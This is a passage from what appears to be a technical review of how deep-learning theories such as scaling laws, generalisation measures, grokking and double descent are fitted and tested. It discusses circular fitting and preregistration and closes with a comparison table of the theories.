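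Li and colleagues conclude that most of the papers did not meaningfully validate their law. They list about 24 of the 51 as validated (own count), but they also accept confidence intervals and goodness of fit as validation, and at least three of the 24 relied on these. Most of the other validated papers extended the curve to larger models and checked whether it held. This suggests that between 11 and 21 of the 51 papers did so (own estimate).

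These figures don't measure circularity, because a researcher can leave a fitted curve untested without claiming that it explains anything. Validation doesn't guarantee correct constants either. The original Chinchilla fit was faulty, yet it appears on the list as validated.

Li and colleagues also fitted scaling laws themselves, changing one choice at a time, and some of the choices reappeared in the results. When they kept only runs with at most 18 training tokens per parameter, the fitted law put the best ratio below 18 for large computing budgets. When they kept only runs with at least 22, it put the best ratio above 22. A team that trains models only on one side of the best ratio may therefore never find it.

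The starting point of the search can have a similar effect. When Li and colleagues fit the recovered Chinchilla data starting from the published constants, they got almost the same constants back, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. A replication that starts from the published answer can seem to confirm it. Using more starting points doesn't always help. For a set of Llama 3 runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei got a better fit from 32 starting points than from 3,125, because the larger grid did not include the smaller one.

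### Runs that can't determine the constants

Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, examined a common design in which every model trains on the same number of tokens per parameter. Suppose that number is 20 and both exponents in the Chinchilla formula are 0.35. The loss above the floor is then

A / N^0.35 + B / (20N)^0.35 ≈ (A + 0.35B) / N^0.35

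The runs determine the sum A + 0.35B but not A and B separately. A = 400 and B = 2,000 fit exactly as well as A = 1,100 and B = 0 (own calculation), even though B = 0 would mean that extra data never helps. If the exponents differ slightly, the runs can separate the two terms, but only weakly.

Kricheli and colleagues started from Li and colleagues' survey and collected 206 candidate papers. In 24 of them, researchers fitted a law for both model size and data and reported enough about their runs for the design to be checked. Eleven designs, including Chinchilla's, varied the ratio of tokens to parameters enough to pass, and 13 did not. Three of the 13 used a single ratio. One of these three, DataDecide, had already reported that eight versions of its scaling law failed to beat a simple baseline that used only one model size.

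Most of the failures were mild. Kricheli and colleagues say that such fits only weakly separate the effects of model size and data, but can still be used. In their experiments on models with 5 to 77 million parameters, designs with more varied ratios gave better predictions for held-out models in 97.3% of comparisons.

Some researchers outside language modelling now test their laws on new runs. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law for particle-physics models to 136 combinations of model size and compute budget, then predicted the losses of five models trained afterwards with up to 113 times as much compute. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) held out evaluation datasets instead of larger models, which checks for a different kind of overfitting, where the model settings that look best on a few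 datasets do worse on another.

### Tests of generalisation measures

Before most of this work on scaling laws, researchers had a similar problem with generalisation measures. These are numbers meant to indicate how much worse a network will do on new data than on its training data, a difference known as the generalisation gap. Two examples are the weight norm and sharpness, which describes how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly. The measures can't use validation data, so they aren't circular in the strict sense. But researchers usually tested each one on only a few networks, where a measure can track the gap by chance or because both depend on something else.

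Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran the first large comparison. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varied seven settings such as depth, width and learning rate, and computed 40 measures for each network. For every pair of networks, they checked whether the one with the higher value of a measure also had the larger generalisation gap. They summarised the results with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair agrees, −1 if every pair disagrees and about 0 if the measure is unrelated to the gap.

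They realised that a measure could score well by tracking only one of the settings. For example, a measure that matched a network's depth perfectly and was otherwise random would have a τ of 0.362. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over all seven settings, which reduced the depth measure's score to 0.11. The weight-norm formula's correlation with the grokking delay has the same weakness, since the formula's value and the delay both changed with the modulus.

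Many norm-based measures did worse than chance. Networks with higher values tended to have smaller generalisation gaps, especially when the training method added randomness. One of these measures came from a proven bound on the gap, but the bound was too loose to show which networks would generalise better. Sharpness-based measures did best overall.

A measure that predicts generalization well on average can still fail in particular settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures in each experimental setting separately, using 1.6 million comparisons. Every measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. This standard is harsh because one bad setting is enough to fail. Some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the settings on SVHN alone, but none was reliable across both datasets in the study. A competition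 at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 scored entrants' measures on networks the entrants had not seen.

### Proposals for better practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar criticise circular fitting as well as other narrow explanations that researchers invent after the fact for a single surprising phenomenon. Such phenomena are popular topics. At each of three leading conferences in 2024, between 108 and 149 accepted papers mentioned double descent, grokking or lottery tickets. They point out that researchers can always explain a result perfectly by listing every calculation the network made and every change to its weights, but such a list teaches nothing general.

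According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that would perform as well if trained alone. To find it, researchers train the large network, remove the less important weights, reset the others to their starting values and train again. The second training run could fail, so this procedure tests whether such small networks exist. But it identifies the small network only after the large one is trained, and attempts to find it beforehand have had limited success.

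Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to use these phenomena to test broad theories, such as the long-standing account of how error depends on model complexity. Their checklist covers what an explanation predicts beyond the setup it came from and whether the researchers controlled for other causes. They also recommend reporting negative results and preregistering experiments.

They judge theories mainly by whether they lead to something useful, which is separate from where the key quantity came from. A fitted scaling curve is useful to a developer even if nobody can explain its exponent. The exact theory of grokking in linear models has no fitted constants but would help few developers. Broad theories can also contain circular fits, so researchers would still need to check the source of each number.

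According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI conferences and journals don't currently require preregistration. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's pretraining, illustrates what a requirement might involve. The researchers recorded every main metric, threshold and predicted direction in a dated public file before they had the data. They then listed each prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score, including a failed one from the pilot experiment. They also trained networks with three more seeds and left the results unexamined for a later test. Most of this takes discipline but little extra computing power.

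Simon and colleagues, writing in April 2026, are more optimistic about theory. They expect a quantitative theory of deep learning that resembles mechanics in physics, and one of their examples has a key quantity that needs no fitting. Suppose the loss is ½sx², where x is a weight and s is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to

(1 − ηs)x

If s is greater than 2/η, x overshoots zero by more at each step. In real networks that use the whole training set at every step, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays close to it. Researchers choose η before training, so they know the predicted value in advance. For a learning rate of 0.02, it is 100 (own calculation). The theory explains why the curvature stops rising, but there is still no quantitative explanation of why it rises in realistic networks.

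Simon and colleagues are more cautious about scaling laws. They say no framework can yet robustly predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings, and they call such a prediction a decisive test of any theory. They cite Cagnetta and colleagues' work on language statistics as recent progress. They also think the observed exponents don't look like simple fractions, whereas Liu and Gore argue that several are one third.

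They advise theorists to look for simple laws by experiment, but warn that most quantities don't follow one, or don't seem to until someone plots them against the right variable. The search can also turn up a coincidence, like the count of prime-valued weights, so any law found this way needs a preregistered test on new networks.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the main theories from the earlier sections. They were selected because they are prominent or instructive, so the proportion that involve circular fitting can't be used to estimate how common it is in the literature.

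| Theory | Key quantity | Source | Independent measurement | Strictest test so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-norm delay law | Ratio of norms before and after grokking | Read from the same trained network | Partial: a later version calibrates a threshold on one combination of settings | 26 runs with other settings, average error 17.7%; no comparison with a rule that ignores the norm |
| *Omnigrok* | Critical weight norm | Measured outside the run | Exists: separate runs at fixed norms | Delay inversely proportional to weight decay; no forecast of its length |
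| Circuit efficiency | Critical dataset size | Defined by the outcome | Missing: no calculation from measured efficiencies | Ungrokking, a new effect predicted without a value for the critical size |
| Representation theory of grokking | Rate of the slowest correction, λ₃ | Measured before the run | Exists: the list of training examples | Transition at about 40% of the examples in one small addition task |
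| Grokking in linear models | Ratio of input dimensions to examples | Fixed by derivation | Exists: researchers choose the ratio | Close match with simulated training |
| Lazy-to-rich training | Output scale and suitability of the initial features | Measured before the run | Exists: known before training | Changing the output scale lengthened or removed the delay |
| Effective model complexity | Largest dataset the training procedure can fit | Read from the same trained network | Partial: needs no test error, but researchers choose the tolerance | Peak moved in the predicted direction; in one fine-tuning test it came well after the threshold |
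| Double descent in linear regression | Parameters per example | Fixed by derivation | Exists: a simple count | Peak in the predicted place in simulations; a similar count roughly worked for image generators |
| Effective number of parameters | Weights given to the training labels | Read from the same trained network | Exists: needs no test labels | Double descent curves became U-shaped, partly because of how the count is defined |
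| Fitted scaling curves | Exponents and loss floor | Fitted to the same curve | Missing, but forecasts don't need one | Preregistered forecast within 0.2% at about 300 times the compute |
| One-third scaling law | Exponents for time, width and depth | Fixed by derivation | Not needed for the exponents; the coefficients are fitted | Comparison with the runs used to fit the coefficients |
| Data-manifold theory | Dimension of the data | Read from the same trained network | Clearest for artificial data | Artificial tasks with a chosen number of inputs; only a weak test on language |
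| Skill-frequency theory | How fast skills become rarer | Fitted to the same curve | Partial: clusters of gradients, with a large error | Artificial data with chosen frequencies, average error 0.015 in the data exponent |
| Kernel regression on images | Variances of the inputs | Measured before the run | Exists, but real tasks also need labels | Close match with learning curves on several image datasets |
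| Language-statistics theory | Decay of token correlations and of entropy | Correlations measured before the run; entropy read from the largest trained model | Exists for correlations; partial for entropy | Data exponents for two sets of text, average error 0.009 |
| Loss threshold for emergence | Loss at which scores start to rise | Defined by the outcome | Partial: estimates from finetuned small models | Threshold differed between two model series with different training data |
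| Metric account of emergence | Probability of getting each token right | Read from the same trained network | Exists: score each token separately | GPT-3's arithmetic improved more smoothly, but jumps remained on other tasks |
| Alarm for induction | Step at which a precursor appears | Read from the same trained network | Exists: available before the outcome | Three preregistered tests, 24 of 25 forecasts correct |

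When researchers know the key quantity before training, the most exact tests tend to use simple models or artificial data. Kernel regression on images uses real data, but its features stay fixed. In these settings, researchers can choose or calculate nearly everything that affects the result, which they can't yet do for a language model trained on web text. The one-third law concerns such language models, but it hasn't been tested out of sample.

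The two preregistered successes in the table, the fitted scaling curve and the induction alarm, are calibrations, and neither has a tested explanation of why it works.

Two theories, circuit efficiency and the loss-threshold theory, have a threshold defined by the outcome. Circuit efficiency predicted ungrokking without needing a value for its threshold, but the loss-threshold theory predicts little without one.

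Whether a number read from the trained network can be used to forecast a run depends heavily on when it is available. The induction alarm comes early enough, but the original weight-norm law and the effective number of parameters can only describe a run afterwards.
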